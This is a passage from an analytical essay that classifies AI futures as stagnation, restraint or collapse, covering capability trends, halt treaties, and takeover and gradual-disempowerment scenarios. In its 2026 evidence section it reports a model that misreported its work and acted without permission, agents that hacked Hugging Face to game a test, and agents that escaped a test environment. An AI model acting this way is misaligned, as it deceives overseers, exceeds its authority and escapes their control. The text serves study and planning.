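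The best evidence against this comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Like the OECD, it measures the length of task that AI completes about half the time, which it calls the "time horizon". In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalled that in January 2026 it was about five hours on software tasks, and that 24 hours had seemed a reasonable guess for the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached an estimated 12 hours, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

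The OECD's Progress Stalls scenario has AI completing four-hour software tasks in 2030, and public models have already gone well past that. Errors in METR's method are unlikely to change this conclusion. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But dividing the 27-hour time horizon by 2.3 still gives almost 12 hours, nearly three times the OECD's figure.

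The data wall has not stopped progress either. OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5 from 2022, that measure how badly each one predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that this measure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A developer that had run out of useful training material would expect the improvement to shrink. Because the sample is all code, though, good material could still be running short in other subjects.

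*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises similar evidence from Anthropic. METR found that the company's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

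One part of the Plateau has held up better. Özcan and colleagues predicted that training with automatic graders would bring remarkable gains on tightly defined tasks but would not generalise well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer, and warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised. But weak performance on these tasks doesn't mean that progress has stopped, and Kinniment and colleagues found that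 models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the usual measures greatly exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam compares projections based on METR's measure with internal records from OpenAI and Google. One projection for September 2026 put the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which would be about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which would be about 9 minutes. Part of the gap arises because the projection is far more generous than METR's measurements. Kinniment and colleagues' figure of 27 hours is for tasks that AI completes only half the time. Even with that allowance, 12 minutes is a very short task for a company that builds some of the world's best AI.

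OpenAI's figures also vary widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running the models. Naam also found that the length of task OpenAI's agents could do reliably grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected. This is evidence against a very rapid take-off but not for a plateau, since the length still grew.

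### What businesses report

Businesses have changed more slowly than the models. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. The share whose organisations use AI in at least one part of the business rose only from 88% to 89%, but it had little room to rise. The share whose organisations use AI at scale rose from 38% to 44%.

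The share of organisations using AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. This is the survey's closest evidence of stalled use, although one flat year could easily be a delay before small firms copy large ones.

Other survey results are stronger evidence of a weak effect. Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as the year before. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

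The flat 37% is limited evidence of stagnation because it counts organisations with any effect on profit, so it would not have changed even if every one of them had doubled its gains from AI. But the share of respondents who credited AI with significant value and at least 5% of operating profit also stayed flat, at about 6%. Respondents estimated the effect themselves, and large changes to how a company works may cost money for years before they increase profit.

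Of the three kinds of stagnation, a weak effect is therefore the easiest to reconcile with the evidence from 2026. Stalled use may describe small firms, but it doesn't describe large ones. A capability plateau could still begin at any time, because fast progress up to November 2026 doesn't guarantee that it will continue. But it would have to begin from models that can do some day-long programming jobs and already speed up AI research, not from the unreliable assistants in the Plateau's version of 2026, which still answer basic physics questions badly.

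That higher starting point makes a capability plateau less likely to produce a flat economy. If models had stopped improving in November 2026, firms would still have needed years to learn to use them.

### A stagnation scenario from late 2026

In an invented example, a country loses 1% of its workforce every year as its population ages. Its government expects AI to more than make up for this loss and plans for the economy to grow by 3% a year. But AI barely improves after 2028. Firms keep adopting it, but output per worker rises by only 1% a year. This is just enough to offset the shrinking workforce, so the economy is the same size in 2036 as in 2026.

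Several ordinary obstacles have combined to cause this:

- **Compute:** developers already use nearly all their available computing power for the training methods that worked best, so they can expand them only as fast as they can get more chips. Hobbs and colleagues expected the training of reasoning models to run into this limit as early as 2026.
- **Energy:** new data centres wait years for a connection to the grid.
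- **Money:** customers' profits stay flat, so lenders charge AI developers more. Customers also ration their use. One in five of McKinsey's respondents already said that operating costs limited how much AI their organisation used.
- **Reliability:** AI can finish a day-long job about half the time, but nobody knows in advance which half, so employees check all of it.
- **Law:** existing liability rules make doctors and engineers answer for every mistake. Parliament wrote those rules long before anyone worried about AI, but they keep a person involved in each decision.

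At the level of society, this scenario fits the flat future well. Continued growth is the next-best label, because income per person may rise slightly if the population is shrinking. Discipline would become a secondary label if parliament had passed the liability rules to protect jobs from AI.

The finance ministry would notice first. Suppose it planned for growth of 3% a year, which would make the economy 34% larger after ten years, but the economy doesn't grow. If tax revenue moves in line with output, the ministry will then collect about a quarter less than it planned. If it considered this future now, it might borrow less or raise the retirement age sooner. The health ministry would keep training radiologists, because if the software never becomes good enough to work alone, it can't quickly replace a missing generation of them. An electricity company would ask data centre developers to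 share the cost of a new power station before building it, so that households don't have to pay for one that nobody needs.

If the best AI stopped improving, the leading developers' rivals would have time to catch up, and engineers could go on making existing models smaller and cheaper. In the Plateau, capable models run on phones and laptops without an internet connection. In the invented country, a criminal in 2036 might need only an old laptop to run AI that required a data centre in 2026, so a security agency would still have to strengthen the defences of hospitals and banks.

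## Disciplined restraint: people choose to limit AI

In a stagnation scenario, AI disappoints the people who want to use it. In **disciplined restraint**, people deliberately limit AI that they could build or use. A scenario has to pass two tests to belong to this family:

- **Ability:** people could have built or used the AI that they do without.
- **Choice:** people set the limit on purpose.

A school without AI tutors could be an example of stagnation or restraint. It is stagnation if the tutors on sale can't teach fractions, which fails the test of ability, or if good tutors exist but the school's network is too slow to run them, which fails the test of choice. It is restraint if the school could have good tutors but the parents vote to keep human teachers instead.

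The ability to build an AI is harder to judge when nobody has built it yet. If governments ban superintelligence in 2029, nobody in 2040 can be sure that developers would otherwise have succeeded. A scenario writer can state that they would have. Without that statement, readers can't tell whether the ban prevented superintelligence or developers would have hit a technical plateau anyway.

Ordinary regulation passes both tests in a small way, since most safety rules keep some product off the market, so the classification depends on how much people give up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay alongside the company's proposal for a law on testing the most advanced models. If such a law allows the sale of every model that passes, the industry can keep growing, as carmakers do despite crash tests, and the scenario is continued growth. The scenario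 would become restraint if a government knowingly set a standard that no new model could meet.

A short delay doesn't count either, because the limit has to be in force at the scenario's end date. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* doesn't qualify, since superintelligence arrives within months of the vote to slow down.

### Five kinds of restraint

People can limit AI through treaties, national laws, company decisions, everyday refusal or force. Not all of these produce what Dator calls discipline. Some fit better in the Houston class called "new equilibrium", which covers compromises that save the existing system.

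| Kind of restraint | Example | Dator's discipline? | New equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Governments stop everyone from training more powerful AI | Yes, because the aim is survival, but people need not share any other values | Yes: countries give up some progress to protect the existing order |
| National limits | One country caps the computing power that developers may use | Yes, if voters put human control above output | Yes, if the aim is to protect existing jobs and firms |
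| Restraint by companies | A developer keeps a finished model off the market | Rarely, because the rest of the economy grows as before | Possibly, but only for the AI industry |
| Public refusal | Patients insist on human doctors and parents on human teachers | Yes, if enough people refuse | Only if institutions can satisfy them with small changes |
| Authoritarian control | A regime bans AI that citizens could use to organise protests | Only if most people believe in the cause behind the ban | Yes: the rulers limit technology to stay in power |

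Public refusal comes closest to what Dator had in mind, because people give up something useful to keep something they value, such as being taught and cared for by other people. The "AI-refusers" in the Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy scenario do this, but they are a minority in an economy that keeps automating. If most people lived as they do, schools, shops and hospitals would have to reorganise to accommodate them.

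An international halt requires much less agreement. An American banker and a Chinese official could both support one because they want to stay alive, and still want as much growth as before. A halt satisfies the decision rule for discipline, but a society organised around values would look quite different.

Whether authoritarian limits on AI count as discipline depends on who believes in the cause. Dator describes discipline as life organised around fundamental values, which can be religious, so a government that bans thinking machines because its citizens consider them blasphemous fits the class. The class excludes a government that bans them for citizens while its police use the best models, because that ban only protects the government.

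### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Researchers have been drafting treaties to stop advanced AI since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a worldwide moratorium based partly on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed draft is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Barnett and Scher, also at the institute, had already described a halt as one of their four strategies.

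The draft mainly limits training, the process that produces an AI model. It measures training by the number of arithmetic operations that the computers perform:

- **More than 10²⁴ operations:** banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** allowed only with the approval of American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Fewer than 10²²:** unrestricted.

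Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as many operations as the upper limit allows. People could keep using such models, but nobody could use more than 10²³ operations to retrain them.

Inspectors can't count operations on computers they don't know about, so governments would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into monitored buildings. A group is large if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so smaller groups could not easily break the ban.

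A limit on computing power weakens as training methods improve. Historically, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds every year. After four more years at that rate, a developer at the legal limit could train a system that would take 81 (3⁴) times as many operations today. The draft therefore also bans research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, but it encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery.

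The United States and China would run the agreement through a two-member council, which could later admit others. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. Those that broke the rules would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on their data centres. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large groups of chips.

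This design is weakest at checking the two countries in charge. The council can order a surprise inspection only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The other would have to rely on its spies, whistleblowers and the permanent monitoring of sites it already knew about. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to run their own verification anyway, since neither would trust the other.

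The halt could last for decades, but it is meant to be temporary. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages, the last of which is the safe introduction of superintelligence. The same plan could therefore count as discipline in a scenario set in 2040 and as transformation in one set in 2090.

### Keeping AI as a tool

Scher and colleagues mainly fear that AI will escape control. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) shares that fear, but argues that superhuman AI could replace people in the economy and in government even if it did what its owners wanted. He would therefore stop developers from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. AI with only one or two of these properties, which he calls "Tool AI", could become very powerful. For example, a program that designs drugs better than any chemist is acceptable if it can't do much else and people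 decide what to do with the results.

Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. Governments would enforce the caps by law and through security features built into the chips, which is feasible because only a handful of companies make them. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. The riskiest systems would also need extensive safety guarantees before anyone built them. Countries could begin with liability and oversight at home and add international agreements later.

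Aguirre compares the limits to those societies have set on eugenics and human bioengineering, which gives the plan a stronger basis in values than the draft treaty has. But he also promises that AI tools would bring economic growth, so the best label for society may be continued growth, with discipline second. Humanity might still build more powerful AI one day, but by deliberate choice rather than because of a race.

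Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on a personal blog, suggests limiting computing power more crudely, by having the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Power stations are easier to count than arithmetic operations, but the post claims only that this would cause a significant delay. A gigawatt limit by itself would not stop research into better methods.

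### What life would be like

Both proposals explain their rules much better than they explain what life would be like under them. Scher and colleagues say that people could keep using existing services such as ChatGPT and that self-driving cars could continue to develop. They acknowledge that the world would give up some benefits of AI and that industry and financial markets would bear costs, but they don't estimate the size of either.

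Aguirre says more about the economy. The essay's website, Keep The Future Human, says Tool AI would remain "an enormous industry" under the caps. The summary of the essay calls for public and non-profit AI development and for ways to share the gains more widely, but it doesn't say how fast the economy would grow or which jobs people would still do. *AI 2040* gives figures for growth, employment and household income under its Plan A.

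Some of the missing detail follows from the rules. Suppose the draft treaty took effect in 2027 and a hospital is planning for 2036. Its software for reading scans could have improved every year, because the treaty encourages that kind of research. The general assistant that writes letters to patients would be about as capable as in 2027. A university with a hundred AI chips would have moved them into a monitored data centre and would use them remotely. Former AI researchers might have to tell inspectors where they now worked. A scenario writer would still have to decide whether the hospital could afford more nurses and whether pension funds had recovered from the fall in AI shares, because the rules don't determine either.

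How disruptive a halt would be also depends on when it starts. Scher and colleagues wrote their 2025 draft when existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much, so it lets people run those models freely. They warn that once AI can substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how developers train it. By November 2026, METR thought that AI was probably behind most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A halt that began now might therefore have to restrict some of the AI that people already use at work, which would make it more disruptive than the draft suggests.

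### Reasons for leaving restraint out

Only four of the eleven AI scenario sets have a full discipline scenario. One possible defence of the other seven is that restraint is a policy, not an outcome, so planners should test it against scenarios. The UK government left its own policies out of its set for this reason.

The defence works only for the planner's own choices. A British hospital has no more control over a ban passed by Parliament than over a recession, and Parliament has little control over a treaty between the United States and China. Restraint also has lasting effects. After ten years, a country might have more trainee teachers, fewer data centres and lower output than it would have had otherwise. Proposals that list the rules but omit these effects make restraint look more like a mere policy than it is.

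Another defence is that restraint would not last. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. In this invented example, the numbers show how much a developer values each result:

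| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer stops** | 2 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 3 | 1 |

Each side gets one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by holding back. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

Inspections can change the result. Suppose a developer caught racing loses its chips and ends up with 0. If the chance of being caught is p and the rival keeps the agreement, racing is worth 3 × (1 − p) on average. That is less than the 2 from keeping the agreement as long as inspectors catch more than a third of cheats. If winning the race were worth 20 instead of 3, they would have to catch more than nine in ten.

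The answer therefore depends heavily on what governments believe about superintelligence. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world will be very tempted to cheat, while one that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, including its builders, has no reason to race even if nobody is watching. Scher and colleagues hold the second view and think leaders would accept a halt if they understood the danger. But they concede that in 2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to one.

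The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some support to both sides. It has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members, so countries can keep up restraint for half a century. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left and built them too. The world has survived those four failures, but a ban on superintelligence might not survive one, according to Scher and colleagues. They compare the danger of a single superintelligence to that of a large nuclear war.

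Even if restraint is unstable, planners have reason to consider it, just as they prepare for booms that end. If a limit on AI held from 2028 to 2038 and then broke down, a hospital would still have had to staff its wards under that limit for ten years.

The remaining argument for leaving restraint out of scenarios is that it is too unlikely. This applies mainly to a worldwide halt, since a school or a hospital can refuse AI without any treaty. Even a deal between the United States and China, something like Plan A, has a 5–20% chance by the AI Futures Project's estimate, and people buy insurance against much less likely events. Still, a scenario is more useful if readers can take it seriously, and the events of 2026 offer some evidence on whether they should.

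### The evidence from 2026

Many people who build AI said in 2026 that they wanted to be able to slow down. In June, Anthropic said that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI, according to Quartz (2026). Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car without a brake pedal. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build tools for slowing AI if that ever became necessary. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes one signatory, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as expecting voluntary slowdowns to become common until developers share safety standards.

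The newsletter The AI Daily Brief listed some of the objections to the July statement. Critics called it naive about China, suspected the companies of wanting rules that would favour them, and pointed out that the companies could stop on their own. This last objection underrates the pressure of competition, but the signatories did give up little by signing, since they asked for a way to slow AI development and none of them had to slow down.

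Anthropic's conduct shows the difficulty. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision critics cited in a November statement calling Anthropic unsafe (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, The Next Web, 2026). Four months after dropping the commitments, Anthropic was asking for a way for developers to stop together. A worried developer in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way. This behavior counts against scenarios that rely on a single company's conscience, but not against those in which governments impose the same limit on everyone.

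Stopping together may be illegal for companies in the United States. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the case rests largely on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down and leaders at the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

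Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself. If the courts agree with them, American companies will still be able to slow down individually, at a competitive disadvantage, but not to coordinate the kind of restraint that might last. A law or an official exemption would solve this problem, and the plaintiffs accept that companies may ask for either. However, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

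The lawsuit is also weak evidence that any slowdown happened. Four executives publicly agreed that a slowdown would be good, but METR's November measurements still showed rapid progress.

In late September, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

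This decision passes the tests of ability and choice, and OpenAI made it while its rivals were free to keep releasing models. But the company immediately turned to making later models safer, and it expected those to be more capable. It announced one of them in November in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The decision was also partly ordinary quality control, because customers have little use for an agent that misreports its work. OpenAI's pauses in training were similar. Axios reported that it stopped once after AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to score higher on a security test. Fortune reported that it paused again in September after its agents escaped from a secure test environment.

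These episodes make delays by companies look quite plausible, but lasting restraint much less so. For restraint to hold until 2035, a scenario needs either someone who can stop all the competitors at once, such as governments frightened by a serious accident, or customers, patients and parents who turn AI down whatever the companies offer. The disputes of 2026 are a poor guide to how many people would refuse AI, because they were mostly about what AI companies and governments should build or allow.

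## Collapse, and how to classify an AI takeover

Dator's collapse class covers everything from a bankrupt village shop to human extinction, whatever the cause. He thinks every collapse has winners as well as losers, so workshop participants assigned this future have to find a way to do well in it.

Some people can benefit from a collapse if it is a depression, in which a repair shop may do better than a car dealer. Nobody benefits from extinction, because nobody survives it. Analysts should therefore record how far society falls in each collapse scenario. If extinction is the only collapse in the set, workshop participants have no aftermath to plan for.

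Dator's remark that clients and many futurists avoid collapse rests on his own recollection, but it fits institutions' AI scenario sets, only one of which includes a full collapse. Researchers who write about advanced AI seem to have no such reluctance, although most of their collapses are of one kind, in which AI replaces or rules humanity.

### Who or what collapses

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI kills humanity and machines then spread through the solar system. An analyst can correctly classify this ending as a collapse of humanity or as a transformation of civilisation or intelligence, depending on the level of analysis.

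Philosophers face the same choice when they define existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts Toby Ord's definition, which concerns the extinction of humanity or a permanent loss of its potential, with Nick Bostrom's, which concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life" and its potential for desirable development. Under Ord's definition, machines replacing people would be a catastrophe whatever the machines did next. Under Bostrom's, it might not be if the machines went on to do science and make art, but it would be if they turned the planet into paperclips. Kasirzadeh chooses humanity for practical reasons, since most of the debate is about people.

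Dator's own practice supports this. His reading list puts Bill Joy's "Why the future doesn't need us" under collapse, although the technologies in it are much the same as those in his transformation class. But humans also become posthuman in his transformation class, so the end of humanity in its present form can't always count as collapse. The classification depends on whether people survive the change. Humanity is transformed if people gradually replace parts of their own bodies and minds, but it collapses if they die and machines take their place, even if the machines learned everything they know from human writing.

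| What happens | Class for humanity | Class for civilisation or intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and builds a civilisation of its own | Collapse | Transformation |
| AI kills everyone and then breaks down | Collapse | Collapse |
| AI rules a small, poor remnant of humanity | Collapse | Transformation |
| AI rules, and people are numerous and comfortable | Transformation | Transformation |
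| People merge with machines | Transformation | Transformation |

The decision rule for collapse does not depend on who is in charge, so the classification in the fourth row may seem too lenient to the many people who would regard permanent rule by AI as a disaster. Analysts should record who is in charge separately.

Whether a set of scenarios looks varied can depend on the level of analysis. The two endings of *AI 2027* are a collapse and a transformation at the level of humanity, but both are transformations at the level of intelligence. Across the eleven AI sets, switching from humanity to intelligence would raise the number without even a partial collapse from five to seven.

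The best solution is to record both labels with their levels, for example "collapse (humanity), transformation (intelligence)", but to count only one level at a time. Otherwise a set with one AI boom and one takeover would seem to cover growth, collapse and transformation, because the takeover would fill two classes. Governments and hospitals serve people, so they should normally count scenarios at the level of humanity.

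### Slow routes

A takeover need not be sudden. Kasirzadeh contrasts the usual "decisive" catastrophe, which a single superintelligence causes, with an "accumulative" one:

1. Many different AI systems cause separate harms, none of them a threat to civilisation.
2. The harms spread and make each other worse, and society gets less able to recover from each new one.
3. An event that a healthier society could have survived sets off a collapse.

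Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has ruined public debate, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, mutual distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

On the day before the attack, this world resembles the World Economic Forum's Age of Displacement and fits collapse only weakly. It becomes a clear collapse when the blackouts bring down the economy and public order. Kasirzadeh argues that it might never recover because the modern world is so tightly connected, and cites the rapid spread of Covid-19's effects. The pandemic does show how quickly disruption can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that recovery would be impossible.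 The scenario counts as collapse even if the world could recover, because a fall to a much lower level is enough.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that needs neither a disaster nor a plot by machines. Firms and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. For over a century, about 60% of output in the United States has gone to pay for labour. If AI does the work better, competition pushes firms and governments to use it. People then earn less and pay less tax, so they have less influence over what firms produce and what governments do. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

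Using one institution to repair another may only move the problem. For instance, if the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in what looks like a wealthy economy. A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows where one turns into the other. Suppose people receive all of today's income and their number stays constant while the economy grows twentyfold:

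- If their share falls to 10%, they have twice as much as before (20 × 0.10 = 2).
- If it falls to 5%, they have the same as before.
- If it falls to 2%, they have 40% of what they had.

Necessities could become unaffordable sooner, because AI systems might outbid people for land and energy even as entertainment became almost free.

Relative disempowerment is a transformation if most people no longer live on wages, though continued growth is the strongest alternative classification. Absolute disempowerment becomes a collapse for humanity when living standards or the population have fallen far below today's. The rule for humanity should refer to what people can consume, because total output would still be rising during such a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues would call even a comfortable but permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe, so a scenario can be catastrophic in their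 sense without being a collapse in Dator's.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces this route to a flowchart, in which AI spreads, takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. Collapse comes at the last step, which is also where the paper recommends acting, by making sure that people's needs are met. This could prevent the collapse, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right about government payments, it would not restore people's influence.

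Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the feedback loops in both accounts only make matters worse, and that society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. The objection is largely fair to Kasirzadeh, who mentions citizens resisting surveillance but has governments respond with more of it. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether people would notice and organise, and answer that companies enriched by AI would use their wealth to sway governments and public opinion.

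Jedlička proposes a different mechanism, which begins when people expect AI to take their jobs or their freedom, perhaps long before it can. Some organise against AI, and others whose living depends on it organise to defend it. Their conflict changes how AI develops. He calls this a "social singularity" because society changes abruptly in anticipation of a technical threshold that AI may never reach.

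Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811–12, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. They are better evidence that people resist a technology than that resistance redirects it. He thinks today's workers may do better, since many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals who can organise more easily.

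A social singularity is a collapse only if the conflict destroys the economy or public order. If the opponents win lasting limits on AI, the result could be discipline. If they lose, AI could spread as before, and Jedlička does not rule out disempowerment or a takeover.

### Collapses that AI did not cause

Five of the eleven AI scenario sets contain a full collapse. AI or the race to build it causes all of these collapses except the one in Tegmark's Self-destruction, in which humanity destroys itself by other means. The Centre for Future Generations' set has no separate ending for a global economic crisis.

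A workshop at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in December 2025 had a similar limit. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes the workshop's two five-year scenarios, which differ in how fast AI spreads. Both assume rapid technical progress, so neither can show what would happen if a war, a pandemic or a financial crisis interrupted it.

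Scenarios in which the AI industry fails within a healthy economy are easier to find. AI shares crash in the Centre for Future Generations' "A bright winter", and an investment bubble bursts in the World Economic Forum's Co-Pilot Economy. In both scenarios the industry recovers or finds new uses for its products, so a lasting failure is still missing.

In October 2026, the IMF estimated how an AI bust would affect the world economy. In its scenario, AI or its profits disappoint investors, American investment falls, Asian exports suffer and share prices plunge. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), says this would cut world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. Another report, 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026), says that world output would be 1.1% lower by 2028 and American output 1.8% lower. The figures don't quite match, but neither report describes a collapse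 of society. Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) says the IMF expects growth of 3.4% in 2027. If growth would otherwise be the same in 2028, the larger loss would still leave about 2.1%. The scenario should be classified as continued growth for society, and as collapse for the AI industry if it failed for good.

A war can also damage AI without ending its development. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged (Fortune, 2026). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes significant disruption to banks, businesses and consumers in the region. But Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that the strikes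 did not end the Gulf's AI ambitions. By October, strong AI investment was offsetting the war's energy shock to the world economy, according to Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*.

A war over Taiwan could do much more damage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that American leadership in AI depends on Taiwan's supply chain, and that a conflict there would threaten the American AI industry. Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026) reports a warning from Raymond Greene, the top American representative in Taiwan, that such a conflict could cost the economy more than the Second World War did. His warning is not a forecast, but it is serious enough to justify a scenario.

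In an invented example, an old dispute over sovereignty leads to a blockade of Taiwan in 2029 and then to war. AI plays no part in starting the war, unlike in the Centre for Future Generations' "Hot war", which grows out of an AI arms race. In the Taiwan scenario, the chip factories close, ships avoid East Asia, and banks fail as trade dries up. World output falls by a quarter and has barely recovered by 2036. The scenario counts as collapse for society, and continued growth is the strongest alternative classification if the recovery comes sooner.

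**Capability.** Developers still have their models, but they can't replace worn-out chips or build larger data centres. Better methods bring some progress, although researchers have less computing power to test them. The best AI in 2036 is only somewhat better than the best in 2029.

**Control.** Governments seize the remaining data centres for military use. This leaves fewer owners to watch, and slower progress gives safety researchers more time. But armies at war may skip safety tests, and the United States and China, now enemies, won't admit each other's inspectors. The draft treaty to halt superintelligence needs both countries to run it, so it can't take effect.

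In one collapse scenario, governments ration computing power and supply armies and electricity grids first. A hospital that replaced most of its clerks with AI in 2028 loses access to the AI, and has neither the money nor the trained people to go back to using clerks. The winners, in Dator's sense, would include dealers in second-hand chips and retired clerks who still know how to run the appointments system by hand.

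## When an empty class should be filled

The hospital might have kept some of its clerks if its planners had considered a war over Taiwan. But planners can't write a scenario for every class they lack, so they need a way to decide which gaps matter. A gap calls for a new scenario if three things are true:

1. The class is really absent from the set.
2. A future of that kind could happen within the period that the set covers.
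3. Considering it would change a decision.

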